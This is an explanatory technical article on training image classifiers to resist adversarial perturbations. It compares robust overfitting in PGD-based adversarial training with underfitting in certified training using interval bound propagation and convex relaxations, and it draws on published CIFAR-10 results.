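# Underfitting in Certified Training and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training

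## Training against attacks and training on bounds

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and that a neural network nevertheless puts in the wrong class. Researchers train networks to resist such alterations in two main ways. In adversarial training, an attack algorithm alters each training image to the network's disadvantage, and the network learns from the altered image. In certified training, the loss comes from a provable limit on how badly the network could do under any allowed alteration, and a verification program can afterwards prove, image by image, that no such alteration changes the answer. (Some certified networks reach the same end by another route, with a cap on their sensitivity built into the design.)

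Adversarial training can lead to robust overfitting, in which a network fits its training images under attack but, as training continues, loses robustness on images outside the training set. Certified training tends to underfit instead, so the network lacks the robustness guarantees it is trained to provide even on many of its training images.

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each experiment fixes a perturbation radius ε, the largest change to an image that the network must withstand. The size of a change is usually its ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value. The usual radii for CIFAR-10 are 2/255 and 8/255. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers that make up an image may move up or down by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, independently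 of the others.

### The min-max problem

A classifier with weights θ gives each class a score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. Ordinary training lowers the average of a loss L, a number that is small when the right class leads by a wide margin. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each image x, with label y, by the worst loss in its neighbourhood:

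minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum runs over every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the perturbation δ that maximizes the loss, and the trainer solves the outer problem by choosing weights that keep that maximum loss small. Min-max problems like this go back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics in the 1930s and 1940s. They are useful here because a small enough inner maximum guarantees robustness to every perturbation in the set, not just the ones somebody tried.

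Unfortunately nobody can compute the inner maximum at scale. For a neural network the exact calculation is NP-hard, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that hard cases often remain out of reach on a reasonable computing budget, despite years of faster verifiers. Every practical method therefore puts a substitute in the maximum's place. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, set the two available kinds side by side in one inequality:

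loss at the perturbation an attack finds ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from a provable bound.

Adversarial training lowers the loss under a particular attack, while certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The worst-case loss can be high even when the loss under attack is low, so a low loss under attack doesn't prove that the network is robust. A low upper bound guarantees that the worst-case loss is also low, but a high one may reflect a loose bound rather than a poor network.

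### From below: projected gradient descent

The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes how the loss changes with each input value and moves every value by the full radius in the direction that raises the loss. It takes one step and relies on the loss being close to a straight line over the whole neighbourhood. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, with a fresh gradient at each:

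δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to δ), −ε, ε).

Here α is the step size, and clipping moves any value outside the radius back to its edge. For each batch, training runs the attack on the images and then updates the weights on the perturbed versions. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2/255 from a random starting point. The seven steps require roughly seven times the gradient computations of ordinary training.

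Adversarial training updates the weights as if δ were fixed, even though δ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies this for smooth functions when δ is a true maximizer. Neither condition quite holds for these networks. As evidence that the update works anyway, Mądry and colleagues reported that the loss under attack fell steadily throughout training.

Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Measured robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack, depends on the attack used. A stronger attack can only lower it towards the true value, which is the accuracy under the worst allowed perturbations.

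It is harder to say how far true robust accuracy lies below the accuracy measured under attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, but, as they acknowledged, it does not rule out an isolated, worse perturbation that gradients do not lead to. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a small network still classified a handwritten eight correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points, but an exhaustive search within the same radius found a version that the network classified as a two.

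### From above: interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the provable bound that takes the least compute and matters most for what follows. It computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer, starting from x − ε and x + ε at the input. Each interval has a centre μ and a radius r, equal to half its width.

An affine layer computes Wz + b from its input z, with a weight matrix W and an offset b; fully connected and convolutional layers are both of this kind. The rules for it are:

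new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W| r

where |W| is the matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute value is what makes the bound safe, because it assumes that every input deviates in whichever direction does most damage to the neuron in question. A ReLU, the usual non-linear unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. It never reverses an order, so it can act on the two limits separately: the new lower limit is max(0, lower) and the new upper limit is max(0, upper).

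At the last layer this yields an interval for each logit. The training loss is then computed on worst-case logits, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. Cross-entropy, the standard loss, depends only on the differences between logits and increases when a wrong class's logit rises relative to the correct one's. Its value on the worst-case logits is therefore at least the true worst-case loss. It can exceed the true value because there may be no single perturbed image that produces all those logits at once.

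Gowal and colleagues tightened the bound slightly. Since only differences between classes matter, they merged the subtraction into the final affine layer and bounded the margin (correct logit minus wrong logit) directly from the last hidden layer. They also mixed the bound's loss with the ordinary loss on clean images. They started with the clean loss alone and moved to equal weights while gradually raising the radius from zero, a phase known as ramp-up.

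Training on the IBP bound adds about two passes through the network, which makes it faster than training against attacks. On a small network for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, an epoch (one pass over the training data) took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, and 8.5 seconds with adversarial training using seven PGD steps. In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues still described IBP-based training methods as the best performers, even though IBP's bounds are looser than those of rival methods.

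### A robust point that counts as an error

A network with two inputs can show the effect of loose bounds. Its inputs, x1 and x2, each lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Its two hidden values are x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and the margin of the correct class over the only other class is 0.3 plus the sum of the hidden values.

x2 cancels in that sum, so the margin is 0.3 + 2·x1. Its minimum is 0.1, at x1 = −0.1, so the margin is positive everywhere in the neighbourhood and the point is robust. PGD would also find this minimum exactly.

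IBP begins with centre 0 and radius 0.1 for both inputs. All four weights in the first layer are 1 or −1, so each hidden value has radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. The lower limit on the margin is then 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1. Because this limit is negative, it doesn't rule out a misclassification, and the point counts as an error.

The mistake lies in treating the hidden values as independent. The first reaches −0.2 only when x2 is −0.1, the second only when x2 is +0.1. No input does both, but an interval keeps no record of which input produced which extreme. (The example has no ReLU, but adding one changes nothing: raise both hidden values by 1, so that the ReLU always passes them unaltered, and take 2 off the margin.)

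With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which is 0.554 for the unperturbed input, 0.644 for the true worst case and 0.744 for the IBP bound. About half of the apparent increase in loss from perturbation comes from the looseness of the bound. So training on the bound can keep changing a network's weights even after the network fits a training point under every allowed perturbation.

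Raising the offset of 0.3 would satisfy the bound, and so would making both hidden values equal to x1. The second change leaves the margin at 0.3 + 2·x1, the same function as before, but the IBP limit becomes 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1, which is the margin's true minimum. The IBP limit depends on how the weights compute a function as well as on the function itself, so training on it can favor weights that keep the intervals from widening.

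### Four accuracies of one network

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, generalizes the example by noting that a loose certificate may fail to prove that a robust network is robust. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) state in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* that a negative lower bound on the margin leaves the question undecided.

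Given enough time, a complete verifier can determine whether an image is robust. It usually uses branch and bound, computing a quick lower bound on the margin and also running an attack. If the bound is positive, the image is proved robust; if the attack succeeds, the image is proved not robust. If neither happens, the verifier splits the problem in two, typically by treating some ReLU as on in one half and off in the other, and repeats the process on each half, where the bounds are tighter. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so in practice every run has a time limit.

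For any one network, radius and set of images, this gives a fixed order:

accuracy under attack ≥ true robust accuracy ≥ accuracy proved by a complete verifier within its time limit ≥ accuracy proved by IBP.

The first inequality holds because an attack can miss a harmful perturbation. The second holds because a verifier can run out of time on a robust image. The last holds because complete verifiers start from bounds at least as good as IBP's and then improve on them. Only the true value, second in the list, can't be observed. "Certified accuracy" may mean either of the last two values, so a figure is of little use unless the reader knows which verifier produced it.

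Gowal and colleagues measured the three observable quantities on IBP-trained networks in 2018. The table shows their reported errors as accuracies on the full CIFAR-10 test set, with a separate network for each radius.

| Measure | Network for 2/255 | Network for 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 70.16% | 49.49% |
| PGD, 200 steps, 10 restarts | 54.91% | 34.77% |
| Complete verifier, 10-minute limit | 50.02% | 32.04% |
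| IBP alone | 44.12% | 31.56% |

When the solver ran out of time, the evaluation used a relaxation that needs less computation, and counted the image as an error if that failed too. The true robust accuracy at 2/255 therefore lies between 50.02% and 54.91%. As in the two-input example, another 5.9% of the test images are provably robust, but IBP cannot prove it. At 8/255 that group shrinks to about half a percent because IBP training produced a network on which the bound works well, not because the bound itself is better at the larger radius.

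The order still holds for networks that never trained on a bound, but it can be nearly uninformative. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) evaluated an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 73.26% accuracy at 2/255 under AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks. A complete verifier with ten minutes per image could prove only 1.2% of the first 500 test images robust. At 8/255 the corresponding figures were 41.62% and 0.0%. Certified accuracy counts only robustness that a verifier can prove, so the first network's true robust accuracy at 2/255 could be almost anywhere from 1.2% to 73%. De Palma also trained another network of the same architecture on a mixture of attacks and bounds, with the first network as its teacher. Its accuracy under attack was slightly lower, at 70.71%, but its certified accuracy on the same 500 images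 was 64.4%.

### Training error, generalization gap and falling test accuracy

People say that a network "does not generalize" when they have seen only a poor test score. The score alone does not support that. For any measure of error,

test error = training error + generalization gap,

where the gap is by definition the difference between the two errors. Suppose two networks both fail on 65% of test images at 8/255. One fails on 60% of its training images, the other on 15%. The first has hardly a generalization problem at all, since perfect transfer from old images to new ones would spare it 5 points. The second has almost nothing else.

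When training error is high, the network needs to fit better, which may require more capacity, an easier optimization problem, or a tighter bound. A wide gap between training and test error calls for more data, stronger regularization (a penalty or constraint that discourages overly complex fits), or stopping training earlier. These remedies can conflict, because regularization often narrows the gap by raising training error, which is unsuitable for a network that already fits badly.

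However, the equation does not identify causes. A classifier that puts every image in the same class has 10% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at any radius, on both training and test images, so its gap is zero even though it has learned nothing. Networks can fail this way in practice, and not only in certified training. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, although the same networks could learn to classify unperturbed images. Wider networks had lower loss under attack. A small gap in a poorly fitted network is therefore weak evidence that the gap would stay small if the fit improved.

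Both errors must come from the same attack or the same verifier. On the 2/255 network in the table, switching from IBP to the complete verifier changes accuracy by 5.9 points on the same images, which is more than the whole gap of the first network above. Certified training error also includes both images on which the network is vulnerable and images on which it is robust but the verifier can't prove it. More capacity might help with the first kind, while a better verifier may be enough for the second.

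Falling test accuracy during training is a separate matter, because it concerns the whole curve rather than just the final training and test accuracy. If test error rises while training error keeps falling, the gap between them must be widening faster than the fit improves. But the gap can also be wide and stable, with test accuracy levelling off at a disappointing value. Going back to an earlier version of the network can help when test accuracy has fallen, but not when it has levelled off.

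In robust overfitting, accuracy against the same attack falls on test images while it keeps rising on training images. Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden failure of training with a single-step attack such as FGSM. Accuracy under PGD collapses on both training and test images because the network has fitted the weak attack rather than the data.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Their plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 gave 85.18% accuracy on clean test images and 0.00% under PGD. Starting each attack from a random point and taking a step of 10/255 raised PGD accuracy to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 returned it to zero. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) plots a run in which the failure occurs around epoch 13, when FGSM accuracy jumps on both training and test images as PGD accuracy on the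 test images drops. The usual explanation is that the loss abruptly stops being close to linear around the images, so the single step no longer finds a harmful perturbation. Because PGD accuracy is zero on both training and test images, there is no generalization gap, and the whole failure is training error in the equation above.

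## Robust overfitting in adversarial training

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that too many epochs of adversarial training can increase a network's error on new adversarial images. Extra epochs usually do little harm in ordinary training. An ordinary image classifier may end up fitting every training image, but its error on new images tends to keep falling or level off, so people usually train it for as long as they can.

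"Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning" repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues at 8/255, using a ten-step PGD attack and training a Wide ResNet, a common type of large convolutional network, for 200 epochs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, was cut to a tenth of its value at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust test error reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to an average of 51.4% over the last five epochs. Robust training error kept falling during this rise, and error on unperturbed test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so neither measure revealed the overfitting.

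The same thing happened on SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes), and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

| Images | Radius (ℓ∞) | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
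| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet figure warrants some caution because robust error varied widely between the last epochs, with a standard deviation of almost 9 points, when Rice and colleagues trained a published network further. The network's error on unperturbed images also rose, from 37.0% to 50.5%, whereas the CIFAR-10 network lost only robustness. On the small-image datasets, robust error rose less when perturbations were limited in ℓ2 norm (the straight-line length of the whole change), by 1.2 points on SVHN, 2.7 on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on CIFAR-100.

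Robust overfitting also occurs with TRADES, a newer method that trains on the ordinary loss on clean images plus a penalty for any change in the network's predictions under attack. Its inventors had reported 43.4% robust error on CIFAR-10, which people took for an advance on PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code to the end, robust error rose from a low of 44.1% to 50.6%. (With their own, slightly stronger attack, the low was 45.0%.) Plain PGD training, stopped at its best epoch and tested with the attack from the TRADES paper, reached 42.3%, so much of the apparent progress had come from the choice of epoch.

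Robust test performance also declined during training with single-step FGSM attacks, even with a step size of 7/255, which is small enough to avoid catastrophic overfitting. Robust test error rose from 53.7% to 59.8%. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this decline cannot be detected by testing the model on the training images.

### How well the networks fit their training images

Rice and colleagues plotted robust training error but gave no values. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports accuracies for a smaller network, a ResNet-18, trained with the same images, radius and learning rates. After 200 epochs, this network correctly classified 84% of training images under attack but only 43% of test images. Its robust test accuracy had peaked at about 53% at epoch 103, when its robust training accuracy was about 60%.

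Robust test error was about 47% at peak robust accuracy (40% training error plus a 7-point generalization gap) and 57% at the end of training (16% plus 41 points). Over the last hundred epochs, training error fell by about 24 points, but the gap grew by 34. The paper reports a gap of under 10 points for ordinary training.

When the network performs best on new images, the attack still succeeds on four in ten training images. Adversarial training can fit its training data, but the version of the network worth keeping does not fit it closely.

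Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, describe the final training error in Rice and colleagues' curve as almost zero, well below 16%. The two figures are for different networks, a Wide ResNet and a ResNet-18, and the Wide ResNet has far more weights. Both final networks fail on a small minority of training images and about half of the test images.

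### Learning rates, penalties and extra images

Robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 starts just after the learning rate drops, so Rice and colleagues first tried gentler schedules. They lowered the rate in many small steps, linearly, and along a cosine curve, and they also tried a cycle in which the rate rises and then falls. The error curves became smoother, but robust test error still began to rise before training had converged, and its lowest value was higher than with the abrupt drop. On SVHN, where training started at a rate of 0.01, robust test error rose before any drop. A low learning rate therefore seems to be enough to cause robust overfitting, even without a sudden drop.

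One schedule, FGSM training with a cyclic learning rate for 50 epochs, ended at its best point. Its final robust error was 53.2%, close to that of the best epoch in the 200-epoch run. But longer runs overfitted again, so choosing the right number of epochs amounts to early stopping.

They then tried the usual remedies for overfitting on a ResNet-18. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the size of the weights. Cutout blanks out a square patch of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. In the semi-supervised runs, half of every batch came from 500,000 additional images labeled by an ordinary classifier. Later work extended this approach to computer-generated images. Each row of the table uses the best setting they found for that remedy.

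| Remedy, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% | 4.4 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% | 8.8 |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% | 2.1 |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% | 2.8 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 40.2% | 47.1% | 6.9 |
| Early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% | 0.2 |

(For the ℓ2 penalty the original table prints 55.2 as the rise, which is a misprint. A second table in the appendix has 51.4% as the final error but a rise of 8.8, and that rise only fits 55.2%.)

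Choosing the best epoch by its error on test images may understate the network's robust error. For the early stopping row, Rice and colleagues therefore held 1,000 images out of training and stopped at the epoch where robust error on them was lowest. That network had 46.9% robust error on the test set, against 46.7% for the epoch with the lowest test error. This small validation set was enough to recover nearly all of the lost robustness, and no other remedy used alone ended training with a lower robust error.

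No penalty setting did as well as early stopping. Small penalties left the overfitting in place, while large ones removed it but made the networks underfit, so the training and test curves coincided at a higher error than early stopping gives.

Only extra unlabelled images gave a real improvement, with a robust test error of 40.2% at the best epoch. The 6.9-point rise in the table is misleading because robust test error in these runs fluctuated over a range of almost 10 points after training error had converged, rather than climbing steadily. Early stopping still helped by selecting an epoch with low error.

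### Larger networks

Rice and colleagues tested whether robust overfitting happens because the networks are too big for 50,000 images. They trained Wide ResNets of many widths, where the width factor multiplies the number of channels in each layer. Increasing the factor from 10 to 20, the largest that fit on their hardware, lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%. At every width, however, robust error rose after reaching its best value, including by 7 points for the largest network.

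As networks got wider, final robust error fell, rose and then fell again. Researchers also see this pattern, called double descent, in ordinary training and often cite it as the reason huge networks do not overfit. It cannot be a sufficient reason in adversarial training, because the same networks overfitted as training continued. More width and more epochs both let a network fit its training images more closely, but width helped on new images while late epochs hurt, so size alone is a poor explanation for robust overfitting.

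Theoretical results also show that a network's size need not be harmful. Shi and colleagues prove that infinitely many over-parameterized networks (networks with more weights than training examples) have arbitrarily small adversarial training error and still do well under attack on new data. The proof requires clean enough data, classes that lie well apart and a small enough perturbation radius. If the true relation between images and labels is smooth, the networks need only slightly more weights than training examples. Even these networks make more errors under attack than on unperturbed data.

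Shi and colleagues show that good networks exist by building them by hand, with knowledge of the data distribution. They do not claim that gradient descent would find them. A robustly overfitted network and a good one can have the same training loss, in which case the loss doesn't distinguish between them. An explanation of robust overfitting therefore has to include why training reaches the overfitted one.

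### Memorized images

In the last hundred epochs, as its test accuracy fell from its peak, the ResNet-18 gained 24 points of robust training accuracy, which means it learned to classify a net 12,000 more training images under attack. These are presumably the harder images, and the network may memorize them individually in ways that are useless or harmful for new images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) names memorization of non-robust examples and a sharp loss landscape as two key factors in the experimental literature. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites work that went beyond correlation by finding which adversarial examples drive the overfitting and then changing the training to counteract them.

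A related explanation is that the labels cause robust overfitting. The attack alters an image, but training keeps the original label at full confidence. If a blurred image of a cat already looks a little like a dog, the altered version may look more like one, but the loss still penalizes any prediction that is less than certain it is a cat. To minimize the loss, the network has to fit something close to label noise.

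*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) traces this account to work from 2022 and contains a result that fits it. In CIFAR-10 runs at 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255, robust overfitting was severe at the larger radii and much less pronounced at 2/255. Larger perturbations can take an image further from what its label describes. They also make every image harder to fit, however, so the result supports plain memorization just as well. (The paper's own proposal concerns which image features the network uses for each class.)

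Contradictory labels cannot be the cause of robust overfitting. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement showing that CIFAR-10 images from different classes differ by more than 0.2 in at least one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 8/255 is only 0.031 on that scale, so the neighbourhoods of two images with different labels never overlap, and some network could satisfy all the labels at once. This leaves the weaker claim that some labels are too confident for the altered images, and that a network can fit them only by contorting its decision boundaries.

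### Sharp minima

Training ends near a minimum of the loss. The minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. As a function of the weights, the loss on new images has a slightly different shape from the training loss. This difference has little effect at a flat minimum but can make the loss on new images much higher at a sharp one.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* measures how flat the adversarial loss is around a network's weights w by moving them a distance α in a random direction d and recording the loss ρ(w + αd). Earlier attempts found no clear connection between flatness and generalization, but they reused the adversarial images of the original network, which underestimates the loss of the altered network. The paper runs a fresh attack at every α and does find a connection. The loss was flat around the weights until epoch 103,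 then grew sharper as the generalization gap widened. Among several training methods, those with flatter minima also had smaller gaps.

The proposed remedy, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), attacks the weights as well as the images:

minimize over w: max ρ(w + v), where the maximum runs over every v with ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖ in each layer l.

For each batch, AWP runs PGD on the images. It then takes one gradient step on the weights in the direction that raises the loss, computes the training update at the perturbed weights, and applies that update to the original weights. The constant γ, around 0.005 to 0.01, limits the weight perturbation to at most about 1%. The procedure adds about 8% to training time.

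A ResNet-18 trained with AWP on CIFAR-10 finished with 54.7% robust accuracy, compared with 44.4% for plain adversarial training. The final figures were 30.3% and 20.8% on CIFAR-100, and 55.9% and 44.5% on SVHN. AWP also raised the best accuracy at any epoch on CIFAR-10 from 52.8% to 55.4%, while the penalties and augmentations in the same comparison did not improve it. Some overfitting remained with AWP, as robust accuracy on SVHN peaked at 59.1% before falling to 55.9%. Gains were smaller on a Wide ResNet, where the best accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 52.6% to 54.0%.

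These experiments indicate that sharpness contributes to robust overfitting, because deliberately flattening the minimum improved the network. But flatness by itself is associated with a small gap between training and test accuracy, not with high test accuracy. Early stopping produced the flattest minimum of the methods compared but not the most robust network, because the network had fitted only 60% of the training images. Raising γ to 0.02 flattened the minimum further but lowered accuracy on both training and test images. Random changes to the weights did not help either. They had to be about as large as the weights to flatten the loss as much as AWP does, and at that size the network could hardly train.

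*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) found the same pattern with other measures of flatness and a wider range of methods. TRADES, AWP, weight decay, stronger augmentation and extra unlabelled images were all associated with flatter minima and better robustness. But if nearly every method that improves robustness also leads to flatter minima, flatness can't be used to distinguish between explanations of robust overfitting. For example, a network may need finely balanced weights to memorize unusual images, in which case sharpness would be a consequence of memorization.

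Stutz and colleagues also link deliberate label noise to flatter minima. If the noise changes from epoch to epoch, this need not contradict the idea that noisy labels cause robust overfitting, because a network cannot memorize a wrong label that keeps changing.

### Smoothness

A third group of remedies is meant to keep the network's predictions from changing too sharply or becoming too confident. In self-distillation, a network trains partly on the class probabilities from an earlier copy of itself, which are less extreme than a label that assigns 100% to one class. Weight averaging replaces the final weights with the average of the weights from many points in training. *Does Order Matter* lists learned smoothing among the methods that mitigate robust overfitting, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* reports that weight averaging, like early stopping, partly reduces it.

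Mixup is a cruder test. It blends images and their labels, so the network is not trained to be certain about a blended image. In Rice and colleagues' runs, robust test error kept falling with mixup, though noisily, while it rose with other methods. However, the mixup network had 23.3% error on unperturbed images, against 18.2% for the early-stopped network, and was no more robust.

Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, give a mathematical reason why fitting under attack could make a function less smooth. Kernel regression fits a curve to data points and is a fair approximation to training very wide networks. Their version minimizes

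the average of max (y − f(x + δ))² + λ‖f‖²,

where the maximum runs over every perturbation δ of size at most ε, and the norm ‖f‖ grows as the function f becomes rougher. They study what happens as ε and λ both go to zero, and the outcome turns on the ratio of λ to ε².

If λ is much smaller than ε², the penalty has little effect. The solution then approaches a function that passes through every training value and has zero slope at every training input, because an attacker gains nothing by perturbing an input where the function is flat. Suppose there are two training inputs, 0 and 1, with values 0 and 1. A straight line through them has slope 1 everywhere. A smooth curve that is flat at both ends must have a slope greater than 1 somewhere in between to make the same climb. The curve is more robust than the line at the training points, but it has steeper slopes away from them, where most new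 inputs fall.

Zhang and Li derive several cases in which adversarial training without enough regularization has a larger generalization error than ordinary regression, and a larger Lipschitz constant, which is the function's steepest slope. With a suitable λ, both become smaller than in ordinary regression. Early stopping can act as regularization, so the theory fits the early peak and the later decline. However, the theory covers regression with very small perturbations, and it describes the final solution rather than the course of training. Applying it to a ResNet at 8/255 is an extrapolation. Still, it gives a reason why a trained function could be worse than the best one with the same fit, which Shi and colleagues' existence proof does not.

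### Attempts since 2025 to remove the decline

Most of the evidence so far dates from 2020 to 2023, and newer papers claim more. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that earlier work mostly offered heuristics to reduce robust overfitting and never traced it to a fundamental flaw in adversarial training. It suggests that the flaw is in the loss. The attacker usually maximizes the same cross-entropy that the trainer minimizes, but a perturbation can raise cross-entropy substantially without achieving the attacker's actual goal of making the network misclassify the image. The revised attacker instead maximizes the margin by which a wrong class's score exceeds the correct class's score, so the game between attacker and trainer is no longer zero-sum.

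The work states in one passage that experiments confirm the revised training eliminates robust overfitting, but elsewhere claims only that it mitigates the problem. The weaker claim seems safer to rely on. If the stronger claim held for other networks and data, it would be evidence against memorization as a complete explanation of robust overfitting, because networks under the revised training still have the same images and labels to memorize.

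*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) focuses on the training data. It notes that researchers have treated ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting as separate problems with different remedies, and it proposes a single framework for all three that groups training examples by their loss. This approach is closer to the memorization account.

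No remedy has solved robust overfitting, and in May 2026 *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* still counted it as a central failure mode of adversarial training. In practice, anyone with a validation set can limit the damage by stopping early. But the resulting network still fails under attack on roughly 40% of its training images, and early stopping does not show how to fit those images without losing robustness on new ones.

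### Certificates for overfitted networks

All these measurements rely on attacks. Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, checked whether the decline also appears in a guarantee. They used randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to an image many times, lets the network classify each noisy copy, and answers with the most frequent class. If the top class has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, no perturbation shorter than

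R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

in ℓ2 norm can change the answer. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The probabilities come from 100,000 noisy copies per image, so each guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than with certainty.

Adversarially trained networks classify very noisy images poorly. At σ = 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 classified only about 16% of noisy test images correctly. When Nandy and colleagues used noisy images to recompute the averages that the network uses to normalize its internal signals, accuracy rose to 62% without retraining. They also found that overfitted networks from full-length training had worse certificates than early-stopped ones, most clearly at large radii.

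So the decline is not limited to PGD. However, the certificates apply to the smoothed classifier and cover ℓ2 perturbations, so they do not show what a complete verifier could prove about the original network at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. At that radius, the adversarially trained network that De Palma evaluated had zero certified accuracy, so its certified accuracy could not decline.

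## Certified accuracy on the training data

*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) compares certified and adversarial training across several datasets and kinds of perturbation, and reports that certified training gives higher error on new images, both with and without perturbation. Either underfitting or a wide generalization gap could explain this result. Telling them apart requires the certified error of the same networks on their training images, which the field's founding papers rarely report.

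### Published training figures

Some of the earliest certified training used a tighter bound than IBP. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, started from the fact that a ReLU is hard to analyse only if its input can be negative or positive within the neighbourhood. If the input ẑ lies between ℓ < 0 and u > 0, their bound lets the output z take any value that satisfies

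z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

The three inequalities describe a triangle that contains the ReLU's bent line. Replacing every such ReLU with its triangle (a convex relaxation) turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear program. Solving one program per image and wrong class would take too long, but any feasible solution of the program's dual gives a valid lower bound on the margin. One backward pass through a slightly modified network finds such a solution. Unlike IBP, this bound accounts for how several neurons depend on the same input. In the two-input example from the first section, x2 would cancel and the bound would equal the true minimum of 0.1.

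In one experiment, Wong and Kolter reached a certified training error of zero. They trained a network with four hidden layers of 100 units to separate scattered points in the plane, and the bound guaranteed that it classified every point correctly throughout a square neighbourhood of radius 0.08. There was no test set. The result shows that training on a bound can fit the data completely, at least when there are few points and they are far apart. For MNIST at a radius of 0.1, they plotted the certified error during training but gave a number only for its final value on the test set, 5.82%.

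In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) extended the method to larger networks and to CIFAR-10. They plotted certified error on training and test images for MNIST at 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but again did not give the training values as numbers. At 8/255 they reported only test errors. Gowal and colleagues, whose IBP results became the baseline for later work, tabulated certified errors for test images.

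| Data | Bound used in training | Radius | Certified error, training | Certified error, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in the plane | Convex | 0.08 | 0% | no test set |
| MNIST | Convex | 0.1 | curve only | 5.82% |
| MNIST | Convex, 2018 extension | 0.1 | curve only | 4.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convex, 2018 extension | 2/255 | curve only | 52.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | IBP | 2/255 | none given | 49.98% |
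| CIFAR-10 | Convex, 2018 extension | 8/255 | none given | 78.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | IBP | 8/255 | none given | 67.96% |

No row has a number in both of the last two columns. A reader could estimate training errors from the curves, but there is no curve for 8/255, where certified networks do worst. The CIFAR-10 plot comes from an experiment with several networks in sequence. Its training curves describe individual networks, but its test curves describe the whole sequence up to that point, so the two are comparable only for the first network.

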